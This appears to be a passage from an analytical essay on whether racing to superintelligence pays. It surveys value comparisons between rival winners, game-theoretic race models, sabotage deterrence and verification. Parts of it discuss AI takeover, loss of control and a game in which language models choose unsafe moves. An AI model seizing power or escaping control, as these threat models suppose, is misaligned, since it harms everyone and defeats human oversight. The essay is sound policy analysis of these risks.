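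Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at MIRI, is more optimistic about people who do solve alignment. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) argues that they should first make sure nobody can destroy the world with AGI, then hand the future to some process that lets values mature. If they do this correctly, he says, it shouldn't matter who does it. He guesses that an AI guided by his own extrapolated wishes would produce much the same future as one guided by everybody's, because he would want everyone to have a say.

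Soares expects people competent enough to solve alignment to be unusually willing to share control. His evidence is that the serious alignment researchers he knows of take egalitarianism for granted and want to avoid imposing their own values. But the heads of governments and companies could employ such researchers without sharing their views.

A commenter on the post objects that human values have no single end point. Even choosing how to extrapolate people's wishes requires judging which changes of mind are improvements, and that judgement will reflect somebody's values. Another commenter replies that people are likely to converge on whether slavery is wrong, and that they don't need to converge on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, because each person can choose their own.

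Even a willing winner might be unable to carry out Yudkowsky's plan, coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated aims. According to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient*, today's dominant approaches to alignment are unrelated to the plan. If the winner's AI just follows orders, r depends on who gives the orders.

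### Selfish rulers and spare galaxies

A selfish winner might still leave plenty for everyone else. Bostrom has pointed out that a tiny share of cosmic resources would satisfy many human wants. If ten billion galaxies are reachable, each person alive today could have one, with more than a billion left over.

To see how this affects r, suppose that a ruler's enjoyment grows with the logarithm of the resources he keeps, x, while his weak concern for others makes him value the remaining resources in proportion to their amount. If W is everything available, he maximises

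a ln x + b(W − x)

where a and b measure how much he cares about himself and others. He does best by keeping a/b, however large W is. If a/b is 1,000 galaxies, he keeps one ten-millionth of the reachable universe and spends the rest on others. Even a slightly altruistic dictator could therefore be almost as good as a saint, if he had the right idea of what was good for people.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that resources on this scale would probably go mostly towards whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, but argues that those wants may not be altruistic. A ruler might value each extra year of bliss as much as the last, or wish to collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to himself. Some people also want more than their rivals have, though a sole ruler would have no rivals.

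Today's richest people don't give away most of their wealth. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could yield $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence about how someone who owned a galaxy would behave, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people altruistic.

A religious or political fanatic might be harder to satisfy than an egoist. He might want every star used for his cause and see any galaxy left to unbelievers as a failure.

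Better advice could make rulers less fanatical. Many moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of these factual questions and point out errors in reasoning. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought that, under good conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

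Forethought doubts this because people have to want such advice before it can change them. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler might also refuse to follow a conclusion that he would accept only after a million years of thought. Forethought compares the problem to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

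Thinking for longer could even make people's values diverge, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same place get further apart the longer they walk. Forethought thinks this is likely if morality has no objective answers, since people who reflect in different ways would have no reason to end up with exactly the same values. If morality does have objective answers, people are more likely to agree on them, but the answers might be so strange that few people would want to act on them.

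These are strong reasons to doubt that all rulers would converge on the best future. They don't show that r is low, because the two sides could reach different conclusions and still produce futures of similar value.

### How both sides could miss most of the value

Both Forethought essays belong to MacAskill's *Better Futures* series (2025), which argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could matter even more than increasing the chance that it survives. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happily and freely, with no war, little suffering and a restored natural world. They argue that even this might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value.

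A utopia could lose most of its potential value in several ways. It might stay in one solar system when it could have filled a galaxy. It might treat digital minds as property, or give them the vote and lose whatever is valuable about human control. Its citizens might let a few people claim all the resources in space, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. People who disagree about ethics will disagree about which of these are mistakes, but almost any detailed view of what is valuable implies that some pleasant futures would miss most of it.

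*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (April 2026) warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be bleak. Our own world without any suffering might be such a future.

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10%. Neither figure estimates r, because they don't compare one winner with another. Suppose our side would achieve 8% of the possible value. Then r would be 0.75 if the rival would achieve 6%, and about 0.13 if the rival would achieve 1%.

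Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest thinking of the future's value as the product of many factors, so that one serious failure can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Small differences between winners can then matter a lot. Suppose there are ten factors, and our side would score 0.9 on each and the rival 0.8. Our side would achieve about 35% of the possible value and the rival about 11%, so r would be about 0.3.

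But if the two sides differ on only one factor, r is about 0.9. A mistake that both would make cancels out. For example, if Washington and Beijing would both treat digital minds as property, that might destroy most of the future's value without giving anyone a reason to prefer either winner. A democratic government that has never considered these questions can't assume it would answer them much better than its rival.

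### What can open societies correct?

The best reason to expect democracies to do better in the long run is that they can change their minds. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. The example supports Aschenbrenner's case for societies that can notice their mistakes.

Forethought describes how groups that suffered discrimination and cruelty in the past organised, protested, went on strike and persuaded others, and how many won better treatment. A government that could permanently suppress all protest would lose this way of discovering its mistakes. Over a million years, the difference between it and a government that allowed protest could be very large, even if the two behaved similarly at first.

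Democracy does less to protect those who can't speak for themselves. By 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, and many of the countries responsible were democracies with a free press. Future companies might design digital minds that never complain about their work, and citizens could then mistreat them for centuries without hearing an objection.

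We also can't be sure that liberal societies have improved because they are good at finding moral truth. Forethought points out that people with modern values will see a history that led to those values as progress. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, prevailing values might be much more authoritarian. Or liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, which depended on human work in a way that an AI-run economy would not.

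An open society keeps this advantage only if it stays open after winning, and it could lose the advantage by accident. An intelligence explosion might force it to decide within a few years who owns the galaxies, before its citizens have time to notice a mistake.

### Cruel rulers and misaligned AI

The strongest case for a very low r concerns rulers who want other people to suffer. Karnofsky makes an exception for them in his ranking, because giving them power could be worse than misaligned AI. An indifferent ruler might leave most of the universe empty, but a sadist or a fanatic who wanted to punish unbelievers might fill it with victims, which could make r negative.

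This is harder to dismiss if, as MacAskill worries, dictators are more likely than most people to be psychopaths or narcissists. But most dictators have used cruelty mainly to keep power. A ruler whose machines had made rebellion impossible would have less use for terror, so we can't infer from past cruelty how much he would inflict for its own sake.

Tom Davidson has argued that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Companies train AI to be honest and considerate, often by higher standards than people meet, while a person who seizes the world is likely to be unusually ruthless. But an AI that seizes power has evidently not learned those standards very well, which weakens the argument. It may also pursue goals that are of no value to anybody. Still, misaligned AI need not be as bad as possible, and the worst people could be worse than an AI with such goals.

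The earlier calculation gave the future after an AI takeover a value of 0. If that future is worth a instead, the most takeover risk that racing can add and still pay is

(1 − d)(p′ − p)L ÷ (1 − (1 − p′)L − a).

If the rival's rule in the worked example has a 30% chance of being permanent and r is 0.1, the limit on how much takeover risk racing could add is about 8 percentage points. If a is 0.2, an AI takeover would be better than permanent rule by the rival, but the limit rises only to about 10 points, because AI takeover would still be much worse than victory. If AI would fill the universe with suffering and a is −1, the limit falls to about 4 points.

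### One ruler or many?

People usually estimate r by comparing governments, but a government's character can change greatly with the person in charge. The Chinese Communist Party's leaders have included Mao Zedong, whose Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions, and later Deng Xiaoping, whose reforms helped make hundreds of millions better off. Whether the party's victory in a race to AGI would be a catastrophe might depend on who led it at the time.

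The same is true of our own side if AI lets a few people seize power. Suppose a democracy's future is worth 1 and any dictator's is worth 0.2. If our side were certain to stay democratic, r would be 0.2. If victory had a 50% chance of ending in a coup, our side's future would be worth 0.6 on average, and r would rise to about 0.33. If a dictator were certain to take over whichever side won, r would be 1, unless we had reason to prefer our dictator to theirs.

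Forethought argues that concentrating power makes the best futures less likely because the people who understand what is valuable may not be among those in charge. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the right values. A randomly chosen ruler would have a 0.1% chance of having them. A randomly chosen group of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of including at least one person who does, and a group of 10,000 would almost certainly include one.

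One good person in 10,000 could have a large effect through moral trade. *Research on Moral Trade* (2015), the Future of Humanity Institute's announcement of a paper by Toby Ord, describes this as an arrangement that everyone involved considers an improvement, even though they disagree about ethics. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about preventing litter, so Bob starts recycling in return for Annie not littering.

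Groups with different values could gain enormously by dividing up space. If most people want a pleasant life near home and a small group wants to create as many happy lives as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have the other reachable galaxies, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Two groups might even share the same resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society of beings with both.

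Trade is less useful when several groups want as much of the universe as possible for incompatible purposes. Forethought's example is two groups who both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. People with the best values might then control only a small share of the resources. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N has altruistic values, altruists might make up 10 in N of the people who keep wanting more however much they have. If N is 1,000, that would be 1%, and trade among the people who keep wanting more might not raise that share much.

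Sharing control also makes threats possible, a danger that a sole ruler would not face. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to torture animals unless he gave her some of his galaxies. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, such threats could make the future worse than nothing if people carried them out. Under majority rule, voters might also ban things that a minority considers the most valuable. A shared future would need laws that prevented threats while letting people live very differently, and Forethought isn't sure that everyone would agree to them.

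Despite these dangers, many rulers seem safer than one if they can prevent threats. The case for our side winning is therefore much stronger if our side would share power with people who disagree with it, including people in the rival country. A democracy that kept all the power for a handful of officials would have few of the advantages that make r low.

### What each view implies for racing

The table applies the earlier worked example to each view. It shows how much takeover risk racing could add and still be worthwhile, using the middle and upper estimates of permanence. An AI takeover again has a value of 0. The values of r are illustrative, because none of these authors gives one.

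Anyone unsure which view is right can average r across the views, weighting each by how likely they think it is, as long as our side's victory would be worth the same in each case. Even a small chance of a sadistic ruler can matter. If r has a 90% chance of being 0.8 and a 10% chance of being −1, the average is 0.62, which raises the limit from 1.6 points to about 3 when the chance of permanence is 30%. But someone who includes that possibility for the rival should include it for their own side too, which would push r back up.

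| View of the two human futures | Illustrative r | Most added risk if q is 0.3 | Most added risk if q is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator takes over whichever side wins, and both are equally bad | 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| Every careful winner would let humanity's values mature, as Soares hopes | 0.99 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| The rival's rulers are selfish but easily satisfied, and leave the rest to others | 0.9 | 0.8 points | 1.9 points |
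| Both sides would miss most of the possible value, largely through the same mistakes | 0.8 | 1.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Our side would correct mistakes that the rival would make permanent | 0.4 | 5.0 points | 12.4 points |
| Our side would share power and allow moral trade, while the rival would have one ruler | 0.1 | 7.7 points | 19.5 points |
| The rival's ruler would deliberately create suffering on a vast scale | −1 | 18.4 points | 52.5 points |

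## What happens when both sides reason this way?

If two rivals both believe that the winner takes everything, each may race even though both would be better off if neither did. The earlier estimates of how much extra risk is worth taking assumed that the rival would not change its behavior in response. But a rival who accepts the same argument will also cut precautions to keep up. Both sides then take the extra risk, while their chances of winning stay much the same. Game theory can help show when rivals end up in this position and when they hold back.

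### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precautions from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the chance that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

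Each team values winning with a safe AI at 1, losing to a team with a safe AI at 1 − h, and a disaster at 0, where h measures the enmity between the teams. If h is 0, the teams don't care who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while if h is 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width μ, each team does best to choose precautions of

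μ ÷ (nh)

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 1, two bitter enemies (h = 1) each choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team's own precautions help it only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field. If the two teams were only half as hostile, they would take every precaution.

Knowing more about a rival's progress also raises the danger. When two teams can see how far apart they are, the leader can safely take precautions equal only to its lead divided by h. If it took more, the other team would gain by dropping its own precautions and overtaking. For two bitter enemies, a lead of 0.1 allows a tenth of the full precautions. A longer lead allows more, but close races are more likely, and the average chance of disaster rises from 50% without this knowledge to 67% with it. This is a problem for proposals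 that governments watch each other's AI projects closely. But an inspector might be able to check that a rival is keeping an agreement without learning how capable its AI is.

### When would two states both pause?

In that model, disaster is never worse than total defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, allow it to be much worse. They consider two states that each either race or pause. If the winner raced, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Pausing removes this risk but sets a state back by 0.15 units of capability. The outcome depends on four quantities:

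- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI (C) is how far below zero a catastrophe would be for both states.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is low, even a small lead makes victory very likely.

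If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Two equal states therefore have a 50% chance each. If σ is 0.1 and only one of them pauses, its chance falls to 18%.

Roussel and colleagues find that both states pause if catastrophe would be costly enough. If they fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race, even if they expect this to end badly. Between these extremes, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races.

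In the fourth situation, only the laggard races. Suppose the winner takes everything, C is 2, σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner is ahead by 0.2. The frontrunner can pause and still have a 62% chance of winning, so it prefers to be safe. But its pause raises the laggard's chance of winning by racing from 12% to 38%, which the laggard thinks is worth the risk. This case should worry anyone who hopes the United States will use its lead for safety, because the leader's caution can encourage the follower to race.

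For two equal states, the formulas in the preprint give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty (σ) | C needed for a state to pause if its rival pauses | C needed for a state to pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | none | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Believing that the winner takes everything makes agreement harder. When W is 1, a mutual pause holds only if the gap between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. When W is 0.7, half that ratio is enough. A government that thinks defeat would be almost as bad as extinction has a C close to zero, so it will race.

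These thresholds depend only on W ÷ (1 + C), so they can also be stated in terms of L, the average loss from a rival's victory in the earlier calculation. With σ at 0.1, equal states can keep to a mutual pause if L is at most about 0.39, and each will pause whatever the other does if L is at most about 0.10. If a rival's permanent rule would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value, and its victory has a 30% chance of leading to permanent rule, L is 0.27 and whether they pause depends on trust. If that chance is 70%, L is 0.63 and both states race. The Chinese government has its own estimate of L for an American victory, and an agreement has to satisfy both governments.

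The model may overstate the appeal of pausing, because in it a state that pauses eventually builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. The result also depends on how risky racing is. If the risk were 5% instead of 15%, C would have to reach 2.9 in the first row for a mutual pause to hold.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. But the decision whether to race depends on what the people in charge believe, and Trump has dismissed the danger.

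### Does a race defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant the racers' assumptions and use them to argue against racing. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. If so, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. It could attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished, and it might expect a limited attack to lead only to a limited war.

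The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, but each weakens the case for racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, in which case it isn't racing for it. The United States might keep its project secret, which would be very hard with such large data centres. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that neither side has time for safety. Spying creates a similar dilemma, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the work, and China has a stronger motive to attack if it can't.

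Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would start a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. The danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China could already fight over it. This seems right for the near future, but it means that acting on the winner-takes-the-lightcone argument becomes more dangerous as the argument becomes more convincing.

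Even a state that avoided war would have to control its AI and prevent whoever commanded it from seizing power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and its restrained rival gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

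Another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that thinks this way will race, and an agreement would change its mind only if the agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

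Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start instead from the prisoner's dilemma, the game that advocates of racing usually have in mind. In their version, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

They then revise three of the payoffs. The payoff for a mutual race falls to 1 because of the dangers it creates. The payoff for racing alone falls to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. The payoff for mutual restraint rises to 5 because cooperation would make AI safer and could reduce the risk of war. The result is a trust dilemma, in which restraint makes sense for a state only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance that its rival will also hold back.

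The sizes of these numbers are invented, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only their order. The order also depends on whether the winner takes everything. Reducing the value of a mutual race to 1 doesn't remove the temptation to race alone. That temptation disappears only once they also lower the payoff from racing alone. They could have lowered that payoff on safety grounds as well, since a state that races alone can still lose control of its AI.

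They make two strong points about safety. The first is that better alignment research would directly address only one of the five kinds of catastrophe they list, AI takeover. The others include preventive war, misuse and a gradual loss of human influence as people hand more and more decisions to AI. The second is that much safety research depends on being able to stop, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour does little good if the developer can't risk delaying it when it fails.

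Rendall and colleagues add the simplest danger, which is that the side that starts a race might lose it, since at most one side can win. A race may also help whoever is least careful. They cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some of whose developers dismissed safety concerns. If all the careful developers wait but a careless one goes ahead, the careless one decides the outcome. A state that is falling behind might also let AI make decisions about its nuclear weapons to protect its deterrent, and even AI that is good at most tasks could misread a crisis.

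They argue that Aschenbrenner's strategy depends on too many things going right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost, and then choose to use its power for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

These papers are less independent than they look. Leonard Dung co-wrote all of them except *The Manhattan Trap*, and two of the preprint's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. But their arguments don't all depend on the same assumption. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, racing invites attack, and if it doesn't, losing is less terrible. Someone who still wants to race has to believe that the advantage is decisive and that the rival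 won't or can't act in time.

### Deterring a race with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Rendall and colleagues quote their worry that officials who fear defeat might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". The three call their proposal mutually assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

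In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account, if one state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first secretly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would try to build it. Sabotage is also much cheaper than a race.

However, the threat may not work for long. Bombing a data centre does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which could eventually let them build superintelligence without huge data centres. AI could also help a project repair its software and catch spies. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government might then fire them at a building because it mistakenly believed a rival was training a forbidden system there.

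Deterrence also requires everyone to know what will provoke an attack. A nuclear test is obvious, but no clear line separates an ordinary new model from one that could start an intelligence explosion. A state that did not take superintelligence seriously might cross the line without expecting a response. States under constant threat of sabotage might also train their AI to work against foreigners and seek power over them, which could make the AI more dangerous to everyone.

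Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach no verdict, because a race without deterrence could also end in war, and a few years of deterrence would at least give researchers more time. The proposal seems most useful as a temporary backup to an agreement, since the agreement could define what each side must not build, which each government would otherwise have to guess.

### How people and language models play the race

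Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared people and language models in a simple race game. In each round, two players representing AI companies secretly choose Safe, which moves them forward by 1, or Unsafe, which moves them forward by 1.5 and gives a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the game lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins a prize of 100, and players who tie share it.

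The winner may then lose everything it earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Pham and colleagues ran 60 trials for each of seven language models and compared their first five rounds with 340 records from people in an earlier experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
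|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People varied far more than any one model, and the best predictor of their choices was what the opponent had just done. This fits the claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In theory, nearly everyone should have chosen Unsafe when the maximum setback risk was 10% or 60%, and hardly anyone at 90%. But the earlier experiment found no clear difference in behaviour between 60% and 90%, so people may not respond to danger as neatly as the models of rational states assume.

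The language models' choices are harder to interpret. In games with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was in front, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if its instructions described a cautious executive and 63% if they described a bold one. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, so a low rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence that a model prioritizes safety.

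The game also leaves out the most important feature of an AI race, which is that a loss of control would hurt everyone, including a rival who had been careful. In the game, a setback hurts only the winner. Still, the game shows how tempting a small violation can be. In a nine-round game, a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%.

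### Can rivals verify an agreement?

The best reply from defenders of racing is that nobody can reliably verify an agreement, and that holding back alone rewards the other side. The preprint's own model supports the second point, since a state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18% if it pauses alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that no government can be certain of this, and that a government's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

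The more the parties fear catastrophe, the less verification an agreement needs. Suppose two equal states believe that the winner takes everything, with σ at 0.1. Each must be about 79% sure that the other will pause if C is 2, 48% if C is 3, and 20% if C is 5. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that verification doesn't have to be perfect, but the one-in-nine chance in their illustration is optimistic. Governments only moderately afraid of losing control would need very good evidence that the other will pause.

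Inspection can also reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. States need to see enough to trust each other, but may refuse to show that much to an enemy. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell forbidden uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when a country hasn't already built the technology into its army and economy.

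Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence meets both conditions. It would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody depends on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in chips could provide further evidence. Their argument was more convincing in December 2024, when they published it. Companies now use the models they sell to speed up their own research, so an inspector who found a huge data centre would still have to determine whether it was serving customers or building a successor, which satellite images can't show.

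Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms could eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips would then stop working, though it might first give researchers valuable time.

Governments could begin with agreements that require less trust. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest cooperating on safety techniques, shared tests and ways to prevent misuse. A state that kept such an agreement while its rival cheated would lose much less than one that had stopped development. They also want penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from racing, but admit that few concrete proposals exist beyond severe economic sanctions.

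The defenders' reply is therefore strong against a long pause by one side, and against a treaty that relies on promises alone. It is much weaker against small steps that each side can check, or a delay that a leader can make without losing its lead, such as those in Amodei's pacing plan. It also doesn't show that racing is safe. If no agreement is possible and both sides race, each still faces all the dangers that made an agreement worth seeking.

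### Making the prize smaller

Rivals could also make winning matter less by sharing the prize. If the winner again takes everything and C is 2, each of two equal states must be 79% sure that the other will pause. If the winner had to give a quarter of the prize to the loser, each would need to be only about 25% sure. Sharing reduces both the reward for cheating and the harm from being cheated, so the same inspectors could support a much more ambitious agreement.

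The promise would have to bind a winner who might be too powerful for anyone to punish. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the incentives of states that think their survival is at stake. OpenAI abandoned its profit cap, which shows that promises to share can fail even when far less is at stake.

A promise would be more believable if the rivals carried out part of it before either knew who would win. They could exchange shares in their AI companies, for example, or give each other guaranteed access to computing power. Each would then hold something of value whoever won, though the winner could still confiscate anything within its reach. AIs could also enforce the promise, but only if both sides trusted that those AIs were aligned, and a race leaves less time to establish that they are.

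Sharing wealth also doesn't protect the loser from conquest. But if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect it, W is already well below 1 for the United States and China. That would affect their choices only if their governments believed it, because each chooses according to the prize it thinks is at stake.
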